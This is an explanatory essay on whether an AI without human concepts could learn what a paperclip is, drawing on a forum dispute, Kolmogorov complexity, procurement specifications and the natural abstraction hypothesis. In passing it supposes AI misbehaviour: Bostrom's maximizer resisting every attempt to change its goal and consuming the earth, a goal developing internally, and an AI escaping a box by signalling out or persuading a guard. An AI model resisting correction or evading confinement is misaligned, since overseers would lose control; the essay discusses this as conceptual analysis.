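# Can an AI learn what a paperclip is without human categories? Shape, material and the definition of physical objects

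## The question and the dispute about paperclips

The question of whether a machine could learn what a paperclip is without borrowing human concepts spans artificial intelligence, psychology and the philosophy of mind. The machine would have only raw sensory data, such as images, sounds, pressure and perhaps the results of its own movements, with no words for any of it. It might divide the world roughly as people do, with paperclips and boxes among its categories, or it might divide it quite differently. In the second case, anyone who wanted it to work with paperclips would have to define them in terms it already had.

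The paperclip example comes from an argument among readers of an online essay about AI. In 2008 the essay's author had warned against generalising about minds, because all humans share one brain architecture, while two AI designs could have less in common than a person and a petunia. One commenter's tentative intuition was that a machine devoted to paperclips would be harder to build than a benevolent one.

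Others thought this was backwards. As they saw it, the hard part of building a superintelligent paperclip-maker is the superintelligence, and the goal adds almost no difficulty, while benevolence can go wrong in many ways. The commenter answered that an AI doesn't start with the concepts of shape and molecular make-up, so somebody would have to explain those first. One participant estimated that specifying a shape would take about a hundred bytes, and the commenter asked in which language. Somebody wrote instructions for bending a length of wire. Somebody else proposed collecting a million paperclips and letting the machine pick out the ones most alike, which led another participant to ask about staples and paperclip figurines, and about who decides which similarities matter. The commenter also held that "box" is just as hard to explain, which is a problem for anyone hoping to keep an AI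 inside one, and that a written account of what humanity would want on reflection might be easier to convey than a paperclip. Someone replied to this last claim that concrete concepts are surely easier than abstract ones.

Part of the disagreement was over the word "paperclipper", which had become a loose name for any machine that fills the universe with copies of some worthless object. One participant complained that the commenter was confusing this broad class with machines that make paperclips in particular. The commenter agreed that a machine with no constraint on what it copies would be easier to build than a benevolent one. The remaining dispute was about how hard it is to teach a machine what one specific everyday object is when the machine has no shared experience of offices and paper.

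The commenter also put the claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. By this measure, the commenter said, paperclips are much more complex than human values if the starting vocabulary is one that a learner could pick up from the laws of physics. By contrast, LessWrong's *complexity of value*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum about reasoning and AI, gives the standard view that the things people want an AI to want have high Kolmogorov complexity, and that no short specification of them will do.

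The commenter reversed the order because human values depend on the whole course of human evolution, while paperclips depend on that and on a good deal of cultural accident as well. This argument is weakened by the fact that a description of a thing need not include its history. A chemist can specify a molecule of caffeine without mentioning the coffee plant. The argument is stronger if an object counts as a paperclip partly because somebody made it to hold paper, since its history is then part of the description.

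Nobody in the exchange calculated any complexities, and no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly in general. The remark about languages is correct, though, because changing the programming language can change an object's complexity by up to a fixed amount, which is the same for every object. Mathematicians usually ignore this amount, but it may account for nearly all of the length of a description that is only a hundred bytes long.

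### Where the example comes from

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the paperclip to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, could serve humanity without any wish to rebel. It could equally have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist every attempt to change it. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not mean the paperclip as an example of something hard to define. His argument needs the goal to be pointless from a human standpoint, but it does not need an account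 of how the machine recognizes a paperclip, and he gives none.

The example is probably a few months older than Bostrom's paper. LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* traces the first mention to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on the Extropians mailing list, where futurists discussed technology. The earliest message anyone has reported finding dates from March 2003, and Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an earlier one. According to the same wiki entry, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

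Yudkowsky has since said that he had something else in mind from the start. In his version, humans give the machine one goal, but it develops another internally, which looks random from outside and happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes a little like paperclips. The wiki therefore renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer". Such a machine needs no concept of a paperclip, because only human onlookers would see the resemblance. Bostrom's machine, whose programmers gave it paperclips as a goal by mistake, must have some internal way to tell paperclips from other things.

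The gap is easiest to see where the goal is most exact. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines a machine whose utility function, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts. In symbols,

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ,

where n is the number of paperclips that ever exist and tᵢ is the lifetime of the i-th. This settles a good deal. One paperclip that lasts for two years is worth the same as two that last for one year each, and a machine that can estimate the consequences of its actions can rank them. The formula does not settle which objects get a t in the first place. "Paperclip" is a primitive in it, a term that the description uses without defining. Everything the commenter was worried about sits inside that one word.

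### Concepts, categories, words and things

Ordinary talk about "knowing what a paperclip is" does not separate the word, the category and the concept. The word "paperclip" is part of English. The category is the set of things the word applies to, including paperclips that no one will ever look at. The concept is whatever in a thinker allows it to deal with paperclips as a kind. Someone who clips papers together every day may have the concept but have forgotten the word, and a parrot can say the word without having the concept.

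Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main answers. The first is that concepts are mental representations, the parts that make up thoughts. The second is that they are abilities, so that having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about them. The third is that they are abstract objects, the meanings of words, which exist whether or not anyone ever grasps them. The choice affects how to test whether a machine has a concept. On the ability view, a machine has the concept of a paperclip if it sorts paperclips reliably and draws the right inferences about them, and nothing more is required. On the representation view, which is the default in cognitive science, this behaviour is evidence of a state inside the machine that produces it. The representation view suits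 the question about machines best, since engineers can inspect a machine's internal states. On this view, a concept is a representation, mental or computational, that a system uses to sort things and predict how they behave.

The classical theory, the oldest theory of how concepts are built, says that most concepts are definitions. BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, and a thing falls under it if and only if it meets both conditions. If PAPERCLIP worked like that, one could install it in a machine by supplying its parts, perhaps WIRE, BENT, HOLDS and PAPER. But each part needs parts of its own, and the process has to stop at something the machine already has. The commenter's complaint was in effect that the usual stopping places, shape and material, are human ones. Psychologists and philosophers have also criticized the classical theory for decades, so it is far from certain that humans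 themselves have a definition of a paperclip in their minds.

Where definitions stop, something else has to connect symbols to the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper. He compared a computer that only manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more entries, so the learner never gets from the words to the things they refer to. Harnad proposed tying elementary symbols to the senses through learned or inborn detectors that pick out the constant features of a category from sensory input. Other symbols could then get their meaning by combination, so that a learner who knew HORSE and STRIPES from experience could learn ZEBRA from a sentence. Grounding, in general, is whatever connects a representation to the things it is about. The Stanford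 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related worry that the philosopher Michael Dummett had about concepts as mental items. If an item in the mind is supposed to explain what a word means, one may still ask what gives the item its meaning.

Unlike Harnad's reader of dictionaries, a learner that starts from its senses has internal states that are connected to the world from the beginning, because light and pressure cause them. It is uncertain whether any of those states is about paperclips rather than glints, thin curved edges, or small cold things found near paper.

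Paperclips and boxes are also artefacts, things that somebody made for a purpose. Water and gold would still be water and gold in a universe without people, but it is much less obvious that paperclips would still be paperclips. A learner that has only sensory data does not observe purposes directly and can at most infer them from what people do.

### Why today's models do not settle it

The commenter spoke of a "de novo AI", and the phrase is worth keeping. A de novo learner is a learning system that starts without human concepts, labels or text, and has only sensory data, and perhaps its own actions, to learn from. (A label is a word or class that a human has attached to an example, as when someone tags a photograph "paperclip".)

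Developers train today's large AI models on enormous quantities of human text, human photographs, or both, so these models are not de novo learners. The concept of a paperclip comes almost ready-made in text. People who write about paperclips also mention wire, paper, desks and stationery cupboards, and a model that learns to predict such sentences learns which things people associate with each other. One of the commenter's opponents made much the same point, arguing that the word "paperclip" is a sufficient specification for a machine that understands human concepts.

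Photographs also carry human categories, though less obviously. Even in a collection without captions, a person chose to take each picture, usually of something that people have a name for, and usually put that thing near the middle of the frame. People have therefore done a good part of the sorting before the machine sees anything. So a current model that can discuss paperclips sensibly, or draw one on request, is good evidence that a machine can learn the concept from material humans have produced, but poor evidence about how a machine would categorize the world by itself.

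### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose that a de novo learner has spent a long time controlling a camera and a mechanical hand in an ordinary office.

The learner would represent paperclips if it had an internal state that reliably occurred when paperclips were present, in shadow or in sunlight, lying flat or standing on edge, and if it used that state to make predictions, such as that the object will slide onto a few sheets of paper and stay there. Handling paperclips correctly does not quite establish this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that one may sensibly describe a chess computer as thinking it good to get its queen out early, though its program contains no representation with that content. A robot hand might likewise handle paperclips correctly because it handles all small stiff objects the same way, without representing paperclips in particular.

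Another question is whether anyone can find the learner's representation of a paperclip and point to it. Suppose an engineer examining the office learner finds a component that responds to every paperclip in the drawer but also to hairpins, and another that ignores hairpins but also ignores plastic-coated clips. Either the concept is spread over many components or the learner never had quite the human one, and to find out which, the engineer has to test it with paperclips she chooses herself. The answer greatly affects how much work remains. If the learner had a million concepts in a numbered list and one of them matched the human concept, specifying which one would take only about twenty bits (2²⁰ is a little over a million), far less than the hundred bytes that the commenter's opponent allowed for a shape. If none matched, somebody would still have to supply the description.

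A representation that lets the office learner sort the contents of drawers without a mistake may still fail as a goal. Sorting only requires the right answer about objects that happen to be in the drawers. If someone sets the machine to make as many paperclips as possible, it chooses which objects to make, and the one that takes the fewest resources to make and still passes its detector may be a speck of bent metal too small to hold any paper.

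Much of the exchange is easier to understand if these questions are kept separate. The proposal to gather a million paperclips and keep the most similar ones is a way of pointing to paperclips. Its author acknowledged that it would leave out many real paperclips but did not mind, because a machine that makes only standard ones is still making paperclips. The commenter had asked for something more, a goal that does not change and a stable ontology, meaning a fixed stock of basic kinds and properties in which to state the goal. Both could be right. The ability of infants and animals to sort objects without words is relevant to whether a learner would represent such things at all, but we can infer rather little from it about what would happen if one of the learner's representations became a powerful machine's goal.

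There are three positions in the dispute about paperclips. The first is that a description of size, shape and material, in terms that any competent model of the physical world would contain, picks out paperclips well enough without mentioning what people want. The second is that the structure of the world supplies the concept, because paperclips resemble one another and differ from other things in so many ways that any capable learner would find it useful to treat them as a kind. The third is that human purposes define the concept, so a learner who knew nothing of people and their papers could have a concept of a certain sort of bent wire but not of a paperclip.

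## The view that a physical description is enough

A rule for a machine whose goal is to make paperclips only has to pick out some objects that are certainly paperclips, because the machine just needs something to copy. It doesn't have to give the right answer for every object that someone might call a paperclip, as it might if the machine's job were to classify things. For example, a description might cover only steel clips of one size and pattern, and so reject plastic, triangular and jumbo clips. These are false negatives, real paperclips that the test rejects, and they do no harm here, as the person who proposed collecting a million paperclips had pointed out. The participant who estimated that a shape takes about a hundred bytes to describe had the same thing in mind.

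One reader tested the idea on people by replacing the paperclips in the proposal with human beings. The resulting definition would leave out a great many people, which matters a lot. The proposer answered that such a definition would be harmless as long as nobody used it to show that someone is *not* a person. That is logically correct, but a machine ordered to protect whatever passes the test would in effect use it that way. So the argument works for paperclips because wrongly rejecting one does no harm. Wrongly accepting something else can do harm, since the machine might make that instead. The description can be as narrow as its writer likes, but anything the machine can build that fits it should be a paperclip.

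The commenter had also treated the difficulty of keeping an AI in a box as a sign that "box" is hard to explain, but this is weak evidence. A cardboard box is no harder to describe physically than a paperclip. Confining an AI is hard because its makers have to rule out every way of leaving, including sending a radio signal or persuading a guard, and a single omission defeats the purpose.

Another argument for the physical view is that a machine capable of turning a planet into paperclips would already have the concepts needed to describe a paperclip physically, so nobody would have to supply them separately. It would have to run mines, furnaces and wire mills, and it could hardly do that without a good model of lengths, metals and how metals bend. Diamond is the clearest example of a goal that can be described physically, since it is carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. Supporters of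 this view think a paperclip differs from diamond only in being a little more complicated.

### A recipe in wire

One participant described a paperclip as a wire 10 cm long and 1 mm in diameter, made of 99.8% iron and 0.2% carbon. Measured from one end, the parts from 2 to 2.5 cm, 2.75 to 3.25 cm and 5.25 to 5.75 cm form half-circles. They all bend the same way, making an inward spiral.

The recipe doesn't work, because the wire would have to pass through itself. Each of the three half-circles is 0.5 cm long, so each has a diameter of 2 × 0.5/π, or about 0.32 cm. If the wire lies flat on a table with its first straight stretch running to the right, it turns back at 2 cm and runs to the left, parallel to the first stretch and 0.32 cm away from it. After a quarter of a centimetre it turns again by the same amount and returns to the line of the first stretch. The third stretch would then have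 to pass through the last quarter-centimetre of the first, and the fourth would run through the second in the same way.

Bends of different sizes avoid the collision. If the three diameters are d₁, d₂ and d₃, the third stretch lies at a distance of d₂ − d₁ from the first, and the fourth lies at d₃ − d₂ from the second. Both differences must be larger than the thickness of the wire, so the diameters have to grow from the inner end of the spiral to the outer end. The straight stretches need changing as well. In the original recipe only a quarter of a centimetre separates the first two bends, whereas in a real paperclip they are at opposite ends. This version works, measured from the inner end:

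| Part of the wire | Original recipe (cm) | Corrected recipe (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| First straight stretch | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| First half-circle, diameter | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Second straight stretch | 0.25 | 1.70 |
| Second half-circle, diameter | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Third straight stretch | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Third half-circle, diameter | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Fourth straight stretch | 4.25 | 1.74 |

The corrected half-circles use (π/2) × (0.50 + 0.65 + 0.80), or 3.06 cm of wire, and the straight stretches use 6.94 cm, for a total of 10 cm. Neighbouring stretches lie 0.15 cm apart from centre to centre, which leaves a gap of 0.05 cm between them. The finished clip is about 3.0 cm long and 0.9 cm wide, close to the size of a real one. McMaster-Carr, an American industrial supplier, sells a paper clip 1¼ inches (3.2 cm) long that holds up to 25 sheets.

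Readers of the original recipe gave it some approving votes, and its author later reposted it unchanged. Nobody in the exchange seems to have drawn the shape it describes. They didn't need to, because anyone who knows paperclips reads "wire", "three bends" and "inward spiral", remembers the object, and pays little attention to the numbers. The recipe pointed those readers to a concept they already had. A learner starting from scratch would have only the numbers, which describe a wire that passes through itself.

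This counts against the claim that the recipe was a sufficient description, but hardly against the claim that one exists, since correcting the mistake takes only a few minutes. The mistake does show that human approval is a poor test of whether a description is complete, because the people checking it fill in whatever is missing.

### Counting the bits

The corrected recipe contains nine independent numbers: four straight lengths, three diameters, the thickness of the wire and the proportion of carbon. The total length and the proportion of iron follow from these. At a precision of roughly 1%, each number has one of a hundred possible values and takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits to state, so all nine take about 60 bits, or less than eight bytes. A paperclip can be made less precisely than that, and with only ten possible values for each number the total falls to about 30 bits.

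So a hundred bytes looks like more than enough. The English recipe is about 330 characters long, or 330 bytes as plain text, but most of those characters spell out words and very few give measurements.

The 60 bits select one shape from a family that writer and reader have already agreed on, in which a round wire lies flat and alternates between straight stretches and half-circles. They also rely on shared conventions too familiar to mention. For example, the length of "0.5 cm" for the original recipe's half-circles is right only along the centre of the wire, since the inner edge is about 0.34 cm long and the outer edge about 0.66 cm. Similarly, metallurgists use "0.2% carbon" to mean 0.2% by weight. The same steel is about 0.9% carbon if one counts atoms, because carbon atoms are much lighter than iron atoms. An engineer would know both conventions from her training, but a machine without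 that training would have to guess.

### A hundred bytes in what language?

The commenter's question has a precise form in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The shortest program has to run on something, and the definition in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) therefore fixes a reference computer. For a string of symbols *x*, the complexity is

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

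where U is the reference computer, p is a program and |p| is the program's length in bits. To apply this to a paperclip, one first has to encode the paperclip as a string, for instance as a list of the positions of points along the wire. That step already assumes a good deal about which features count.

The reference computer has to be universal, which means that it can imitate any other computer if someone gives it a suitable program. For any two universal computers U and V, the *invariance theorem* holds:

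K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c depends on U and V but not on x. The proof is short. Take the shortest program for x on V and put in front of it a program that makes U behave like V. The combination produces x on U, and the only extra cost is the length of the added program. Complexity Explorer, a teaching site for the science of complex systems, compares this added program to a translator between two programming languages.

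For the paperclip, V could be a drafting language with commands for lines, arcs and grades of steel, and U the language in which a de novo learner models the world. If a paperclip can be described in 100 bytes of V, then by the theorem it can be described in U in at most 100 bytes plus the length of the translator. But the theorem does not limit the translator's length. If the translator were 10,000 bytes long, the theorem would allow the learner's description of a paperclip to be as long as 10,100 bytes.

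There is also no neutral language that would settle the matter. For any object, someone can design a universal computer that prints the object's description in response to a one-bit program, which makes the object as simple as anything can be. In *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, Müller (2006) tried to exclude computers that seem contrived in this way, on the ground that unnatural computers should be hard for others to imitate. He gave each computer a probability based on how readily other computers come to simulate it, hoping to single out the natural ones. He concluded that no method of this kind can remove the dependence on the choice of computer.

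The translator has to supply the words that the 60 bits left out, and these words differ greatly in cost.

"Centimetre" takes the fewest bits to replace, though it looks the most arbitrary. Ratios are enough to describe the clip's shape, so one absolute length fixes all its dimensions. A learner that knew about atoms could give the wire's thickness as four million iron atoms side by side, and stating that number to within 1% takes about a dozen bits.

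"Iron" is just as easy to define for a learner that knows the right chemistry, because it is the element whose atoms have 26 protons. But chemists did not discover the periodic table by looking at everyday objects, and a learner with a camera and a mechanical hand might not discover it either. It might instead have a category of hard, cold, grey things that stick to magnets, which would include iron, nickel and most kinds of steel. No number in the recipe could narrow that category to iron.

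"Half-circle" means a path that turns at a constant rate until it has reversed direction. This is easy to write in any language that has position, direction and distance. A learner that predicts camera images well probably has something equivalent to these, although they may not be separate or readable. "Wire" is the vaguest of the four. It means a long, solid, continuous piece of metal with a round and constant cross-section, and human readers also take it to imply that the metal is springy.

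The translator would serve for many objects besides paperclips. Once a machine has terms for length, curvature and metal, the same terms can describe staples, springs and bolts, so counting the whole vocabulary as part of the paperclip's description would be misleading. By the argument from competence, a machine able to make paperclips also has most of that vocabulary already. The commenter's question therefore matters most for a learner that has not yet mastered the physical world, or for one that has mastered it in terms that no engineer can read. In the second case, the description may be only 60 bits long, but nobody knows where in the machine to write it.

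### How industry specifies a paper clip

Bulk buyers of paper clips have reason to write down what they want, and the American government has had a specification for wire clips since at least 1935. The library record for the Federal Standard Stock Catalog Board's *Government supplies* (1936) lists four illustrated pages. By 1988 the document had grown to eleven pages, according to Standards.ie's *CLIP, PAPER, WIRE* (1988), the catalogue record for the last revision. Besides requirements for the clip, its sections cover sampling, inspection, tests and preparation for delivery, and the eight related documents in the record all deal with boxes, packing or marking for shipment.

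That specification covers clips of the "Gem" and "Ideal" patterns. Anyone who buys stationery knows the Gem as the ordinary double loop, so the name can replace the seven lengths and diameters in the corrected recipe. The federal stock catalogue describes clips in no more detail. WBParts' *NSN 7510-00-161-4290 AA2601, A-A-2601, ACC72610*, a reseller's copy of one catalogue entry, gives the material as steel, the design as "Ideal" and the size as "large". It also includes a code meaning that the item has no critical feature such as a tolerance. WBParts also reproduces an entry for a steel "Gem" clip, size "jumbo", with a nominal length of 2.000 inches.

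India's national standard is similar. The Bureau of Indian Standards summarises it as covering wire clips "used to secure sheaves of paper", in standard, streamlined and triangular shapes. According to its record, *Specification for clips, paper* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 1988) refers to only one other standard, which is for writing and printing paper, presumably because a buyer has to try the clips on paper.

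An American purchasing description from 1994 gives dimensions with tolerances, though the clips it covers are not bent wire. Standards.ie's *CLIP, PAPER* (1994) identifies them as the clam type, which the user feeds onto the paper from a dispenser. Integrated Publishing's *A-A-2792A*, a copy of the text, lists five dimensions, lettered A to E, for each of three sizes. In the smallest size, A is 9 ± 1 mm, a margin of 11%, and D is 1.8 ± 0.5 mm, a margin of 28%. The 1% precision in the bit count was therefore stricter than these purchasers required.

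The recipe in wire gave no tolerances. No wire is exactly 10 cm long, so a description that allows no error fits nothing. Engineering documents therefore give a nominal size and a permitted departure from it. They usually attach both to letters on a drawing, since "A = 9 mm" is useless to someone who can't see which edge A refers to. Some also specify how to measure. Under a standard for woven wire cloth kept by NIST, the American measurement institute, inspectors measure the diameter of a strand with a micrometer or gauge and record it to the nearest ten-thousandth of an inch. Here "diameter" means whatever the instrument reads, so a de novo learner could use such a definition only if it had the instrument or a description of it.

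The rest of the clam-clip description is about what the clips do. They must pass through the dispenser without jamming, hold the paper without letting it slip, and have smooth faces and edges, with no defect that might endanger the user or impair the clip's function. These requirements don't mention steel or shape. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, fixed the three sizes of a binder clip by width and required that the handles stay attached during "normal use". A supplier knows what normal use involves, and that it excludes pulling on the handles with pliers.

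Purchasers can be more exact when precision matters, as with staples. *A-A-2707*, the American purchasing description for staples, requires a strip of them standing on end to be within one degree of vertical, and the wire to have a tensile strength of at least 135,000 pounds per square inch. But it describes the temper of the wire by what the staple must do, which is go through the paper and close firmly without buckling or breaking.

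The wire recipe also leaves out temper, which affects how well a paperclip grips. Cold-drawn steel wire is springy, but the same steel becomes soft if it is heated and cooled slowly. A clip bent from soft wire opens under strain and grips badly, yet both wires could meet every number in the corrected recipe. Accepting the soft wire would be a false positive. Such errors are unacceptable in a goal, because a machine that found soft wire slightly cheaper to produce would have good reason to use it.

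Someone who holds the physical view can fix this by adding a tenth number, for strength or stiffness, which takes seven more bits. A test of use can also be described physically, as a pull of so many newtons on a stack of so many sheets of a given thickness and roughness. Industrial documents may mention function only because a test on real paper is easier to write than a list of every property that helps a clip to pass, so these mentions do not show that a physical description of paperclips is impossible. Purchasers also leave many properties open because they do not care about them. According to Aleph India's *steel wire for staples pins and clips is 4224 1972*, a consultancy's summary of the Indian standard for the wire, the buyer specifies the size, and buyer and maker agree on whether the finish is bright, copper, zinc or tin.

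However, purchasers added requirements about dispensers, slipping paper and dangerous edges because they knew what people do with clips and what goes wrong. The wire recipe left out temper because its writer never had to use the result. A list of physical properties can single out good paperclips in a few dozen bits once somebody knows which properties to list, but everyone who has written such a list so far has known what a paperclip is for.

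On the narrower point, the physical view seems to me right about the size of the numbers, but its treatment of the vocabulary seems too hasty.

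## The view that the structure of the world supplies the concept

The wire recipe was short only because its writer and readers already shared words such as "wire" and "half-circle". The second position in the dispute is that the world supplies most of the concepts behind those words. A learner that has to predict what its camera will show next cannot track every atom, so it uses summaries, such as where a rigid object is and which way it points. If only a few summaries work well for prediction, people and machines should arrive at the same ones, and a machine could learn what wire is without anyone explaining it.

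John Wentworth, who works on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, calls this view the natural abstraction hypothesis. His essay *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information relevant to things far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of learners will find and use approximately the same summaries. One can accept some of these claims without the others. For instance, learners might all find the same small summaries without "paperclip" being among them.

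One of Wentworth's examples is a gear. It contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to one number, its angle of rotation. Another is a box of perfectly elastic balls. Any small uncertainty about their starting positions grows with each collision, until an observer can predict only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, which the collisions don't change. "Far away" can therefore mean later in time as well as distant in space.

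In a set of slides, Wentworth words the first claim more cautiously, saying that "we can pick the chunks" of the world so that their summaries are small. Not every chunk has a small summary. A learner that treated the left half of a paperclip, some air and a corner of the desk as one object would need separate summaries for the metal, the air and the wood, and would still have to track the other half of the clip. It would do better to treat the whole clip as one object.

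An early test used an artificial world, a network of randomly connected variables with bell-curve noise. According to a summary posted under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information, depending on the counting method. This supports the claim that summaries are small, but it is not evidence that they match human concepts, because people have no concepts for the regions of a random network.

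The way children learn words is better evidence about human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. Suppose a drawer holds 100 objects. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide them into paperclips and everything else, and if a child considered all of these equally likely, hearing "paperclip" about one object would teach her nothing about the other 99. If she had already sorted the drawer into eight kinds, one example would be enough. So children must do most of the sorting before they hear the word. But the kinds they find could depend partly on the brain architecture they share, and a de novo learner would share only the world with them.

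### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses in its model to explain what it does observe. The bias of a coin is one, since we only see heads and tails. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

*Mediation* means that the parts are independent of each other for anyone who knows Λ:

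P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Anything that one part reveals about the other is already in Λ. *Redundancy* means that either part is enough by itself to work out Λ, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂,

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

An introductory essay, also called *Natural Latents*, illustrates both conditions with a pair of drawings. Alice covers a sheet with random green and purple lines. Bob gets a copy of only the green lines and adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures because they contain all the information the pictures share and nothing else. A summary that left out a green line would fail the mediation condition, since the pictures would still share something the summary did not explain. If it included one of Alice's purple lines, it would fail the redundancy condition, because nobody could recover that line from Bob's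 picture.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. For redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the average number of bits that someone who has seen part Xᵢ would still need to state Λ. In a gas at equilibrium, this error is very small for temperature because any fair-sized portion gives nearly the same reading. And once an observer knows the temperature, the molecules in one portion give almost no help in predicting those in another.

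### The theorem about two learners

The main theorem concerns two latents over the same parts. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′.

If there are two parts and the conditions hold exactly, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given Λ. By redundancy, both functions equal Λ′. Let p be the probability, given Λ, that Λ′ has some particular value. The probability that both functions give that value is also p, because both equal Λ′. But it is also p × p, because they are independent given Λ. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1 and anyone who knows Λ also knows Λ′.

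If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left about Λ′ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Somebody flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree, except when the coin is almost fair. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first majority averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem therefore implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the majority.

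Suppose an engineer's model of the world contains a latent Λ and a machine's model contains a latent M. If Λ is natural and M satisfies mediation, then Λ is a function of M, so the machine's concept contains enough information to calculate the engineer's. If M is also natural, each is a function of the other, and they differ only in how they encode the same information.

The engineer can't get this guarantee any other way. Her latent has to be a function of any mediating latent the machine might use. The machine could use X₁ itself, which mediates trivially because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. The machine could also use X₂. Her latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

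A machine that stored X₁ as a raw photograph, and had no concepts, would also satisfy the theorem. The engineer could calculate her latent from that photograph, but only because she could calculate it from any photograph. So the theorem guarantees that the machine contains the information, but does not establish whether the machine represents it separately or where an engineer would find that representation. Wentworth and Lorell give one reason to expect a separate representation, which is that a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited memory or bandwidth will tend to use it. They offer this as an intuition, and the theorem does not cover it.

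The theorem also assumes that the engineer and the machine divide the observations into the same two parts and assign the same probabilities to what they will observe in them. Each one's latent must account for everything that connects the parts. A natural latent must also exist, and many pairs of parts don't have even an approximate one.

The same-probabilities assumption is hard for a machine that learns from scratch to meet. After long experience, an engineer and a machine might predict the same camera images equally well, but the theorem does not apply while the machine is still learning. It also does not apply to a machine with sonar and an engineer with eyes unless they find something both can observe.

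### One rigid clip

The corrected paperclip from the wire recipe contains about 7 × 10²¹ atoms. Each atom's position takes three numbers to describe, or about 2 × 10²² numbers in all. If the clip's shape is known, six numbers describe its position and orientation, and three are enough if it is lying on a desk with a known side up.

Dividing the wire at its midpoint, 5 cm from either end, puts the two smaller bends in the inner half and the largest in the outer half, so neither half is just a straight piece of wire that could belong anywhere. If a camera can locate any point on the wire to within 0.1 mm, two points 2 cm apart on one half give the clip's direction to within about 0.4 degrees. That is accurate enough to predict the far end of the other half to within roughly 0.2 mm. Either half is therefore enough to determine the position and orientation of the whole clip, so redundancy holds.

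Mediation holds nearly as well. The two halves of the clip move together, so somebody who knows the clip's position and orientation learns almost nothing more about where one half is by looking at the other. The random jostling of the atoms at one end is unrelated to that at the other. But the two halves share a temperature, which the latent has to include. If somebody pulls the loops apart, the latent also needs a number for how far the clip has opened.

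The choice of parts matters. A reader of the essay *Natural Latents* objected that no single atom in a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog. A reply accepted this and suggested perhaps asking whether most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms are enough to identify the dog. For a paperclip, 2% of the atoms scattered at random through the metal would trace its whole outline, but 2% in one lump would be a 2 mm piece of wire. The suggestion also has a technical flaw, because information can be encoded so that a sample of 2% reveals it but no smaller sample reveals anything. The reply described the problem as an active topic of research.

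A simulation could test whether the mathematics finds objects without human help. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* drew offers of help, and a reply to them proposed simulating some realistic objects as many small elements, then calculating how a slight change in each element's starting position affects every element's final position. The main patterns in the resulting table should each involve the elements of a single object. The reply called purely rigid bodies an uninteresting case because the method would obviously work for them. One reader tried it with hundreds of simple particles over more than a thousand steps. The numbers grew out of control even though the arrangement looked stable, and the reader couldn't tell whether the cause was microscopic chaos or a mistake in the program.

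So a learner has good reason to treat one rigid clip as one thing, and reason to remember its shape, which stays the same while its position changes. But the same is true of a hairpin, a key or a pebble. The natural latent of a single clip gives the learner an object with a position and a lasting shape, but not yet a kind to which other objects could belong.

### A batch from one machine

*Natural Latents* moves from objects to kinds by treating groups of individuals as the parts. A single dog may be atypical, with three legs for example, but two separate random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs will give nearly the same picture of what dogs are generally like. Someone who already has that picture learns little about one group from the other.

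The same procedure works very well for paperclips from one machine. Suppose the machine is set to a fixed length and individual clips vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. The average of 10,000 clips is then accurate to about 0.001 mm. If two people each measured 10,000 clips and rounded the average to the nearest 0.1 mm, they would disagree only about one time in ninety, when the true length was very close to a rounding boundary. Given the machine's settings, the errors in one person's clips are unrelated to the errors in the other's, provided someone has shuffled the clips first. The machine wears as it runs, so clips made one after another resemble each other more than the settings alone would explain.

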